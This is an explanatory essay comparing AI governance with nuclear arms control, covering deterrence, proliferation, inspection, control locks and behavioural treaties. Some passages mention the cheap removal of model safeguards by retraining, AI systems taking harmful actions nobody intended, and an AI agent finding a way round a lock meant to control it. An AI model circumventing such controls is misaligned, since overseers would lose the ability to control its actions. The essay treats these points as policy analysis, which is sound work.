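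Deterrence works less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country with nuclear submarines can retaliate after an attack, so it can wait. A country that wanted to stop a rival's superintelligence would have to act before the system was finished, so it would need to know how far along the project was. Seismographs can detect a nuclear test on the other side of the world, but from outside, a decisive training run may look like any other work in a large data centre. The country could easily attack too early, over a project that posed no threat, or too late.

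Plutonium is also much harder to share than software. A government that gives away a kilogram of plutonium no longer has it, while anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another. Klyman and Piliero add that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little more. Chips still limit how many copies someone can run. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that any policy for stopping the spread of AI is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. They would rather build many defences across society.

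Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because a power station can run on fuel that is unsuitable for a bomb. The United States relies on this difference in its agreements with nearly 50 countries. AI has no such dividing line, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Governments also built every nuclear weapon, whereas in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero.

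The greatest difference is that an AI system may take harmful actions that neither its makers nor its users intended. A nuclear weapon has one use, and it doesn't choose its target or launch itself. Even when the designers of Castle Bravo got the yield badly wrong, they knew that it would explode and where. Most of the danger from nuclear weapons therefore comes from accidents and from the people in charge. AI systems can be dangerous in those ways too, but inspectors who only counted chips would not notice a system taking harmful actions that nobody intended.

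Nuclear powers use permissive action links, which lock a weapon until someone enters the right code. Klyman and Piliero say the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other's weapons were secure. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for an equivalent for AI. A lock on an AI agent would have to keep out unauthorised people, as a warhead's does, but also withstand the agent itself, which might be better than its designers at finding a way round the lock.

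Klyman and Piliero don't think any single analogy for AI is enough, and they mention that researchers at Cambridge listed 55. They favour borrowing from agreements that limit how countries behave rather than what they own. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, for example, the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but accepted rules about operating close to each other and warned each other of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could similarly warn one another before a large training run or after a serious AI accident.
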